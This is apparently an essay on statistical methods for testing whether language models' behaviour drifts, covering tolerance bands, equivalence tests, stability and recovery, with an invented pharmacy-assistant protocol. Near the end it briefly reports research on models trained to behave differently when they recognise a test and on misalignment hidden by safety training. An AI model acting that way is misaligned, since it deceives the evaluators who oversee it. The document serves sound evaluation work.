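The most defensible tolerance band is based on how much harm a change would do. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, refuses 90% of them and complies with the other 1,000. If the refusal rate fell by 5 percentage points, the service would give 500 more harmful answers a month. If the operator will accept at most 100 more, the band is 1 percentage point, and the test needs thousands of prompts.

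Gringras makes a similar conversion, expressing a 7.3-point fall as one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. By the same arithmetic, the ±2 band allows one extra in 50. Someone who knows the product but no statistics can then judge whether the band is reasonable.

The same drop in percentage points can mean very different relative increases in harm. A fall in refusals from 90% to 85% increases harmful answers by half, while a fall from 99% to 94% multiplies them by six. A system that starts near 100% generally needs a narrower band.

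Harm is harder to estimate for graded scores. For quantized models, Kaplan used a band of ±0.3 rating points, which was the smallest difference the pilot runs could detect and was smaller than any effect the AI judge had described as noticeable. Kaplan set the band before the main run and calculated how many prompts other bands would require. The 220 prompts gave an interval of ±0.11 points, and narrowing it to ±0.05 would have required about 1,100.

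Comparing a tolerance band with a much larger difference doesn't show that changes within the band are harmless. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), for example, uses ±5 points because two groups of models in its data were 30 to 48 points apart. The study also gives results for ±3 and ±7 points, so readers who disagree about the band can check whether the conclusion changes.

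### Borrowing the band from a change already accepted

Where harm is hard to quantify, a tester can measure the drift caused by a change that everyone already accepts and set the tolerance at that amount. Richter and colleagues set two tolerances this way for their betting test. Each tolerance is the average profit per prompt, as a fraction of the stake, that the best available bet could make from the difference between the two versions.

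For an audit of toxic language, the measured distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings was 0.0038. For a scenario in which a developer monitors translation quality, the distance between Llama 3 with simple prompts and Llama 3 with a few worked examples in the prompt was 0.0072. This developer wants an alarm only if an update changes translations more than a different style of prompt would.

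The width of the tolerance largely determined what the toxicity audit found. At the strict setting of 0.0038, the audit detected all five fine-tuned versions of Llama. Richter and colleagues then widened the tolerance in steps to 0.076, the distance between the original and the Llama model trained to refuse less. Detection rates fell as the tolerance approached each version's distance from the original. At 0.076, twenty times the strict setting, most of the same changes counted as acceptable.

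A band borrowed from an earlier change is justified only if accepting that change was justified. If nobody checked whether the new sampling settings made the model more toxic, the band may permit a harmful increase in toxicity. The distance also measures only the size of a change, not its direction. The worked examples slightly improved Llama's translations, but a tolerance based on that improvement would also permit a deterioration of the same size.

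### Why noise alone is a poor basis for a band

Some testers accept any change no larger than the system's own run-to-run noise. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this standard to compressed models, on the grounds that the original model's scores vary between runs anyway.

The amount of noise between runs indicates how much drift a test could miss, but drift that small can still be harmful. Suppose a model's refusal rate on harmful requests averages 90% and varies between 87% and 93% from run to run. After an update, it averages 88%. Most new runs will fall within the old range, but the model now complies with 12% of harmful requests instead of 10%. Over thousands of users, the random variation averages out, but the 2-point increase in compliance remains.

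A band based on noise also makes the test more lenient when measurement is poor. The noise in an average score shrinks as the tester collects more answers, so a tester with 50 prompts would get a wider band than one with 5,000. An erratic system would also get a wider band than a steady one. If the band is 1.96 standard errors of the drift, and the system passes whenever the measured drift is inside it, the tester is again testing only for "no significant difference".

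The tester still needs to know the noise to decide whether a test can support the chosen band. If 1.645 standard errors is more than the band's width on one side, no result can pass, and the tester needs more prompts or a weaker claim.

### A promotion threshold inside the noise

Ignoring noise is also a mistake, because an unmodified agent's results can vary between runs. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, a case study of one financial research agent, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the unmodified agent seven times on the same 18 questions. An AI judge scored each run against 149 criteria. The agent met between 105 and 123 of them, a range of 12 percentage points, and its running costs differed by up to 17% between consecutive runs.

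The researchers then used a program that proposed changes to the agent and tried each one in a single run. By default, it kept a change if the pass rate rose by at least 1 point or, when the goal was to save money, if costs fell by at least 5%. Both thresholds were well within the variation between runs of the unchanged agent. If one picks two of the seven unchanged runs at random and treats the second as an "improved" agent, it clears the 1-point threshold 45% of the time and the 5% cost threshold 31% of the time.

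One change that the program kept had raised the score from 109 criteria to 116, but two of the unchanged runs also scored 109 and 116. After a further change, the agent met 130 criteria, more than in any unchanged run, and its pass rate was 14 percentage points above its starting value. But on nine new questions, the gain was 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +7.2.

Galeone and colleagues had written a stricter rule before opening the new questions. They counted a saving as real only if the whole confidence interval for the cost ratio was below 0.83, the lowest ratio they had seen between consecutive unchanged runs. A cheaper version of the agent passed, at 0.34 times the original cost (interval 0.22 to 0.58).

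Noise was a suitable yardstick there for judging whether the saving was real, but less suitable for deciding whether the cheaper agent was still accurate enough. The agent's pass rate was 3.7 points lower than the original's, with an interval from −8.9 to +1.1, and the rule classed this as "within noise". Under a tolerance band of ±5 points, the same result would be inconclusive.

### Bands set by convention

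Many studies set the tolerance band at a round number such as 5 or 10 points. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, compared models' accuracy on the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean, using a band of ±10 points fixed in advance. The differences ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, and they concluded that accuracy in the two languages was equivalent. One model met this standard with a tenth fewer correct answers in Korean (44.5%) than in English (49.5%).

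A tolerance band chosen by convention can be hard to defend afterwards. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) also uses ±10 points, and acknowledges that its archived materials contain no justification based on costs or statistical power. It measured a fall of 10 points, exactly at the edge of the band, so the test did not establish equivalence.

A small change in the tolerance band can reverse the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language models by their average prediction error. Five pairs are equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten are at 0.03. Anyone who chose between those margins after seeing the data could have reported either result.

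The tester can at least fix a conventional band before collecting any data, unlike a band chosen to suit the results. A convention is a tolerable starting point if the tester then works out how a drift of that size would affect users.

### One-sided bands and absolute ceilings

For some behaviours, only one direction of change is harmful. A tester worried about a model refusing *fewer* harmful requests can check just the lower end of the 90% interval. This is a non-inferiority test, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as showing that one method is worse than another by less than the margin, if at all. With a 5-point margin and a 90% refusal rate, the test needs about 446 replies per version, compared with 617 for the two-sided test.

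A model that refuses everything would pass that test, so the tester needs a second one-sided band for harmless requests, where the problem is a rise in refusals. The two margins can differ. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 points for accuracy but advises a smaller margin where a wrong action would be much worse than a human review.

A drift band is unsuitable for severe behaviour. A band of ±5 percentage points would pass a model that never gave instructions for a weapon before an update but gave them in 4% of replies afterwards. It would also pass a model that gave them in 4% of replies both before and after. An absolute ceiling on the failure rate avoids both problems because it applies whatever the baseline was.

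Suppose the ceiling on the failure rate is 0.1%. The tester needs about 3,000 replies without a failure to put the 95% upper limit below the ceiling, or about 4,740 replies if one fails. A system's failure rate has to be well below the ceiling for it to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails 0.05% of the time, half the permitted rate, would get through 3,000 replies without a failure only 22% of the time.

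Updates meant to change behaviour need different limits for different kinds of request. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) points out that a single limit on how many answers may change can't certify such an update. If a fifth of requests are medical and an update deliberately alters half of the medical answers, 10% of all answers change, so a limit below 10% would reject the update even if every other answer stayed the same. Testing only for accuracy can miss unintended changes, because a medical update could rewrite a tenth of the model's legal answers and still pass if they were equally accurate on average. The paper proposes that the developer declare in advance where behaviour may change, and that the tester apply a tight limit everywhere else.

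### Pass, fail and inconclusive

A test that can only return pass or fail usually counts uncertain results as passes. Bhardwaj's framework for testing AI agents adds a third verdict, *inconclusive*, for when there are too few trials to tell. It defines a regression as a fall larger than a chosen margin, and reports one only if the fall is also statistically significant.

The 90% interval gives a simple version of the three verdicts. The examples use a band of ±5 points.

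| 90% interval for drift | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −4.6 to −1.4 | Pass: all of the interval is inside the band |
| −12 to −6 | Fail: all of the interval is outside the band |
| −6.7 to +0.7 | Inconclusive |
| −9 to −3 | Inconclusive, although behaviour has clearly changed |

The last case would fail Bhardwaj's rule, because the measured fall of 6 points is significant and larger than 5. It would not pass the interval rule either, but the result would be inconclusive because the true fall could be only 3 points.

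An inconclusive result at a narrow band is not evidence of drift. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit of a hosted model and tested whether the effects of gender, ethnic origin and university had changed. With a band of ±0.20 standard deviations, five of nine effects passed the equivalence test. With a band of ±0.10, none did, but according to the paper, the test had too little power at that band for the ethnic-origin comparisons.

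A tester who responds to an inconclusive result by adding prompts until the interval fits will pass too many systems. One solution is to plan a second look in advance and use a 95% interval both times, which keeps the total risk of false reassurance at or below 5%. If the tester in the earlier example had planned to look after 200 prompts and again after 1,000, the system would still have passed narrowly at the second look, with a 95% interval ending at −4.95.

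### When nobody fixed a band in advance

If the tester did not set a band beforehand, the best option is to report the tightest one the data support, which is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. For an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, that band is ±2.9 points.

Kaplan's drift study reports these equivalence bounds for comparisons that found no significant drift. Some of the results for self-interest show how much such findings can differ:

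| Comparison | Drift | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 100 harmful examples in the prompt against 100 correct ones | +0.9 | −0.6 to +2.5 | ±2.5 |
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful training against 0% | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Llama, 0% harmful training against the original model | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | ±8.6 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful training against 0% | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | ±9.2 |

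All four comparisons would count as "no significant difference", but the last two don't rule out a drift of more than 8 points. Kaplan compares the bounds with a reference of ±5 points, which was not fixed before the measurements. The bounds don't depend on that reference, so a reader can compare them with any tolerance band.

The bounds include only the noise the analysis measured. The ±2.9 figure omits possible differences of up to about 3 points between server instances, and adding the full 3 points would widen it to nearly ±6. It also applies only with reasoning on, because the same trained model drifted by 30 points with reasoning off.

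*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls figures of this kind "exclusion bounds" because they rule out large effects without implying that smaller ones are negligible. It treats one result as inconclusive because the bound, at 0.43 standard deviations, is wider than any tolerance band it could justify. A bound can be very tight with enough data. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether eight models could report that someone had altered their internal activity. Their reports distinguished altered from unaltered runs 50.07% of the time over 11,216 paired trials, where guessing gives 50%, and the analysis ruled out an advantage of more than 0.15 points.

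A tolerance band proposed after the results are known should be clearly labelled as such. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering models by altering their internal activity, suggested a band of ±7 points after the main results were known. All five comparisons fell within it, even with 98% intervals to account for making five claims. *PRISM* still calls the analysis exploratory because nobody had shown that a 7-point difference was too small to matter.

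## Deciding whether the system is stable

An equivalence test can show that an average score stayed inside its band. That may or may not mean the system is stable, because people use "stable" for at least five different properties.

### Five meanings of "stable"

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 harmful requests before a hostile conversation, midway through it, and after ten calm turns at the end. The tester repeats each stage once to see how often the scores agree. The tolerance band is ±5 points.

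| Meaning of "stable" | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same score when asked again | 98% of prompts get the same score both times, at every stage | Stable |
| Same average before and after | 90% refused before and 90% after (90% interval for drift −1.8 to +1.8) | Stable |
| Same score on each prompt before and after | 12% of prompts flipped, compared with 2% between repeats | Not stable |
| Inside the band throughout | 80% refused during the hostility (90% interval for drift −12.0 to −8.0) | Not stable |
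| Back inside the band afterwards | 90% refused after ten calm turns | Stable |

The model complied with twice as many harmful requests in the middle of the hostile conversation, but a tester who measured only before and after it would report no drift in the average.

A system can also have a steady average without being consistent on repetition, as Huang found with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency and robustness separately. To measure consistency, they run an agent on each task five times. If its success rate on a task is *p*, it scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. To measure robustness, they divide the agent's accuracy under a perturbation by its normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. An agent that always solved the same 50 of 100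 tasks before a change, and always solved only the other 50 after it, would score 1 on both measures even though every result had reversed.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found low consistency even in the newest. Most handled failing tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) defines another property, *semantic stability*, as the share of a question's paraphrases that get the most common answer when the temperature is zero.

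The right meaning of "stable" depends on the claim. A company that promises to keep serving the same weights needs the prompt-by-prompt meaning, while a crisis helpline needs its assistant to stay inside the band throughout.

### Repeated prompts and reworded prompts

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from psychological testing. *Sampling stability* is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, and *perturbation stability* is agreement between versions of a prompt that differ only in details that should not matter.

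Their test offered a model a choice between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens (an invented currency) and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They offered each of the eleven payments 50 times and estimated the payment at which the model was indifferent. The table shows how much that estimate varied, in tokens, so larger numbers mean less stability. The first column is a standard deviation, and the others are the largest differences between versions of the prompt.

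| Model | Same prompt repeated | Prompt reworded | Options reversed | Payments shown together or separately | Answer format changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four on every measure. (The text of the study calls it "substantially more stable", which contradicts these figures.)

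The near-zero figures for the other three models call for some caution because they all come from one gamble, and the payments rose in whole tokens. A model that always chose the gamble when offered 9 tokens and always chose the payment when offered 10 would show no variation, even if its true point of indifference had moved from 9.1 to 9.9 tokens.

The researchers also tested 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Both kinds of stability generally improved from one generation to the next, and the models moved closer to choosing the option with the higher expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest the two trends are connected, because a model that calculates the expected value will get the same answer however the question is worded.

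That kind of stability may not carry over to other situations. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly varied on the 20-token gamble. But when the expected value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the model went from being risk-neutral to accepting a sure payment about 8% below the expected value. The researchers call this a lack of *consistency*, which they treat separately from stability because people may want a model to be more cautious when more is at stake.

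### Measuring recovery

A claim that a system recovers from a perturbation should include three figures: the largest departure from the baseline, the time to return, and the offset that remains. Suppose a refusal rate falls from a baseline of 90% to 78% during a hostile conversation, returns to within 5 points of the baseline six turns after the hostility ends, and settles at 87%. The largest departure is 12 points, the return takes six turns, and the remaining offset is 3 points.

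The largest measured departure from the baseline tends to be an overestimate because it was picked for being extreme. If an unchanged system is compared with its baseline in ten independent readings, each with a standard error of 2 points, the lowest reading will be about 3 points below zero on average. Collecting fresh answers where the score was lowest gives a fairer estimate.

To measure the time to return, a tester needs a rule for what counts as a return. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) tracks a score for an agent's emotional state. After the score reaches its lowest point, the paper counts the agent as recovered on the first turn when the score is positive again. If this doesn't happen before the dialogue ends, it counts the agent as not recovered.

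A single good reading can be misleading. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that an agent pursuing an attacker's goal may briefly return to its proper task by accident, for example because both tasks need the same tool, and then drift again.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines recovery with three numbers, *p*, δ and *k*. With probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft rules that an agent obeys falls more than δ below 100%, the share must return to within δ of 100% in at most *k* steps. The paper stresses that this is weaker than never leaving that band. If *k* is 3, an agent could repeatedly spend three steps outside the band and one inside and still meet the definition. A tester can rule this out by requiring several consecutive readings inside the band.

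The recovery rate should include only the runs that encountered the perturbation, as in *When Tools Fail* (2026). If 40 of 100 runs never call the broken tool, and 30 of the other 60 recover, the recovery rate is 50%. Counting the 40 as recoveries would raise it to 70%.

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) divides a test into three phases. In the nominal phase, the agent works normally and the tester sets an alarm threshold from its ordinary variation. The tester then introduces a fault in the perturbation phase and checks whether the agent returns to normal in the recovery phase. The agent counts as recovered only when its drift score falls to 85% of the alarm threshold, so a score that hovers around the threshold is not repeatedly counted as a recovery.

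Or applied this to an agent that had 30 steps to research a question with a search tool. From the fifth step, the tool returned passages meant for a different question. The drift score measured how far the passages were from what the agent expected. The monitor detected drift in 79% of 120 episodes, but the agent recovered in only 3% of the episodes with detected drift, or about three episodes. These recoveries took four steps on average. Reporting only that average would wrongly suggest that the agent usually recovers quickly. The fault continued to the end of each episode, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if the fault had been removed.

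A version of the agent without recovery controls set off the alarm in just 7% of episodes. It looked stable because it had adapted to the wrong passages, and it ended up further from the original question.

### How long to watch

Whether the system is stable depends largely on how long the perturbation stays in its memory. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) fed GPT-4o mini's output back to it for 30 steps and partway through inserted text meant to steer it elsewhere. The outputs were then grouped into clusters of similar text.

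With 400 tokens of inserted text, 67% of runs ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run of the same prompt. But two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters 35% of the time, so the insertion raised the rate by about 32 percentage points.

Many of these changes did not last. When the loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, the inserted text dropped out of memory within 10 to 15 steps. In that setup, 36% of runs left their original cluster after the 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. When the loop kept its full history, this share rose to about 50% after a 400-token insertion and 75% to 80% after a 1,500-token one. How often the same model recovers therefore depends on how much history the surrounding software keeps.

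Watching for longer also changed some results. After 2,000 tokens were inserted into the full-history loop, Kaplanski checked how many runs were in the cluster they had first moved to. The share was 32% at step 29 and 46% at step 79, so some runs had left that cluster and come back.

A tester should watch at least until the perturbation has left the system's memory. If it never leaves, the tester should watch for as long as a typical real conversation lasts. If the system's behaviour has not returned to baseline by then, the tester should report "no return within N turns", where N is the number of turns watched.

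### What a single index can hide

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines twelve measures of a team of AI agents into an Agent Stability Index. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability.

| Group | Measures | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | Similarity of outputs, similarity of reasoning, accuracy of stated confidence | 0.30 |
| Tool use | Choice, order and settings of tools | 0.25 |
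| Coordination | Agreement between agents, efficiency of handovers, keeping to roles | 0.25 |
| Behavioural boundaries | Answer length, new kinds of error, human intervention | 0.20 |

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

The three measures in a group share its weight equally, so human intervention counts for 0.20/3, or about 0.07. If that measure fell from 1 to 0 because people had to correct the agents all the time, the index would fall only from 1 to 0.93. All three boundary measures could fall to 0 and the index would still be 0.80, too high to raise an alarm. If every measure had started at 0.94, the index's typical starting value in Rath's simulations, the result would be 0.752, also too high to raise an alarm. None of the twelve measures covers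 whether the agents refuse harmful requests.

Rath's evidence comes from 847 simulated workflows, so its headline figures, such as a 42% fall in task success, reflect the assumptions of the simulation. They can't show whether 0.75 is a sensible threshold for a real system.

A single number can still be useful. If all twelve measures fell by the same small amount and their noise was independent, the index's standard error would be about 3.4 times smaller than that of a typical single measure. The index could therefore detect a slight general decline that no individual measure would reveal. One number is also easier to plot over time and to compare between systems.

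Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score but exclude safety from it. An average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Bhardwaj and colleagues also use a weighted index, but their framework counts a single violation of a hard rule as a breach of contract, whatever the index value.

Averaging over kinds of perturbation can hide problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that the strength of perturbation at which a model's performance collapses depends on the kind of perturbation. A single breaking point averaged over all kinds would therefore be a poor estimate for each of them.

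An index is most useful as a reason to look more closely at the separate scores.

### A verdict covers only the conditions tested

Kaplan's medical experiment shows how wrong a verdict on stability can be under conditions that weren't tested. The table compares the copies of Qwen3.5-9B that had some harmful training with the copy trained only on correct advice, and also shows how often each copy gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

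| Harmful share of training | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the copy with 75% harmful training passes an equivalence test with a band of ±3 points. If an operator then switched reasoning off to save money, the model would give the aligned answer 30 points less often and harmful medical advice 42% of the time.

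The exact size of the hidden drift is uncertain. Kaplan measured this copy without reasoning in two later experiments and found drifts of −21 and −23 points. All three figures are far outside any reasonable band.

In one of the later experiments, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing it from −20.9 points to −4.7, even though the limit usually cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning allows the model's original safety training to take effect again. Kaplan's experiments do not show which explanation is right, or whether larger models behave the same way. The ceiling on the scores accounts for part of the effect, but it can't account for a 30-point difference.

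Measurements of the model's internal activity also suggest that the training had changed it. When 75% of the training data was harmful, a measure linked to power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. Such measurements need a matched control, however, because training on correct advice alone shifted this measure about twice as much as the further shift caused by harmful content. A tester without access to the model's internals can learn much the same by testing it with reasoning turned off.

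A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, so results from test questions may not hold in ordinary use. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. Among the self-interest questions, answers to the more test-like ones did not drift any more or less than answers to the others. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study had no real user questions for comparison. It also can't rule out that a model hides drift on purpose. Hua and colleagues, whom Kaplan cites, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test.

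The verdict also does not cover untested behaviours or formats. Kaplan's main experiments covered three kinds of behaviour, all in chat. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but the model remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues build this limit into their definition of a reliability certificate, which must list its assumptions and scope, including the tasks and model versions, and does not carry over to an upgraded model.

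### Stable does not mean good

A model can pass a drift test while behaving badly, for example by complying with 40% of harmful requests both before and after an update. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a more stable system does not necessarily make better decisions, and Kaplanski points out that a model can settle into a false claim and repeat it consistently. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user does not share. A stability report should therefore give the score as well as the drift, and say whether the initial score was acceptable.

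### A worked protocol

A pharmacy chain has an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. It should refuse harmful requests, such as how to get sedatives without a prescription, and answer harmless ones. The chain wants to know whether abusive messages from a customer change either behaviour. The chain switches the assistant's reasoning off at busy times, so it tests the assistant with reasoning on and off. All the figures are invented.

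1. **Lock the baseline.** The tester records the model identifier, system prompt, temperature (0.7), token limit, prompts and scoring instructions. The perturbation is ten abusive turns from a customer. The comparison is ten polite turns of the same length on the same subjects. Each test question comes either straight after the tenth turn or after ten further neutral turns, in separate copies of the conversation.

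2. **Set the limits.** The service gets about 500 harmful requests a month from customers who have become abusive. The chief pharmacist will accept at most 20 more harmful answers a month, which is 4 percentage points. The same limit applies to harmless questions. Only falls matter, so each band has a lower edge and no upper one. The assistant must also refuse at least 90% of harmful requests after abuse, and a single set of instructions for a fatal overdose fails it outright.

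3. **Choose the sample size.** Each reasoning setting gets its own verdict, which requires four passes (two behaviours at two times). For an unchanged system to have an 80% chance of passing all four, each test needs about 95% power if the tests are independent. In the pilot, 8% of prompts flipped, so each test needs (1.645 + 1.61)² × 0.08/0.04², or about 530 prompts. The tester prepares 600 harmful and 600 harmless requests, each with its own pair of abusive and polite conversations. The full test takes 9,600 answers.

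4. **Check the scorer.** Two pharmacists label 200 replies without seeing the automatic scores or the conversations. Half of the replies come from abusive conversations. The scorer agrees with the pharmacists on 97% of replies in both halves. Unfinished replies count as failures in every condition.

5. **Check the procedure.** The tester runs the polite conversations twice and finds no significant drift in any of eight null tests. As a positive control, the tester removes a safety rule from the system prompt, which lowered refusals by about 6 points in the pilot. The full procedure measures a fall of 6.3 points, with a 90% interval from −8.4 to −4.3, and correctly fails the altered assistant.

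6. **Run the test.** The tester sends the abusive and polite versions of each prompt together in random order, then scores all the replies in one shuffled batch. The results show the drift after abuse compared with politeness, with 90% intervals.

| Reasoning | When asked | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Straight after | −1.3 (−3.2 to +0.6) | −1.3 (−3.1 to +0.4) |
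| On | Ten neutral turns later | −0.7 (−2.3 to +1.0) | −0.3 (−1.8 to +1.2) |
| Off | Straight after | −10.0 (−12.5 to −7.5) | −1.0 (−2.9 to +0.9) |
| Off | Ten neutral turns later | −3.0 (−5.0 to −1.0) | −0.3 (−2.0 to +1.3) |

With reasoning on, all four intervals stay above −4. The lowest refusal rate after abuse is 94.0%, with a lower confidence limit of 92.2%, so the assistant also meets the 90% requirement. None of the 600 replies to harmful requests straight after the abuse contains instructions for a fatal overdose, but this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.5%.

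With reasoning off, refusals clearly fall too far immediately after the abuse. Ten neutral turns later, the remaining drop is 3 points, but the interval extends past −4, so the test can't confirm that they have recovered.

The tester writes one verdict for each setting:

> The tested version of the assistant was stable after ten turns of customer abuse in English-language chat, with reasoning on and temperature set to 0.7. The rates at which it refused harmful medicine requests and answered harmless ones were each less than 4 percentage points below the rates after polite conversations, both immediately after the abuse and ten neutral turns later. The test used 600 paired prompts per behaviour, and each comparison holds at one-sided 95% confidence.

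With reasoning off and all other conditions the same, the assistant was not stable. Its refusal rate for harmful medicine requests fell by 10.0 percentage points immediately after the abuse (90% interval 7.5 to 12.5, 600 paired prompts), which exceeds the 4-point limit. The test did not establish that the rate had recovered ten neutral turns later.
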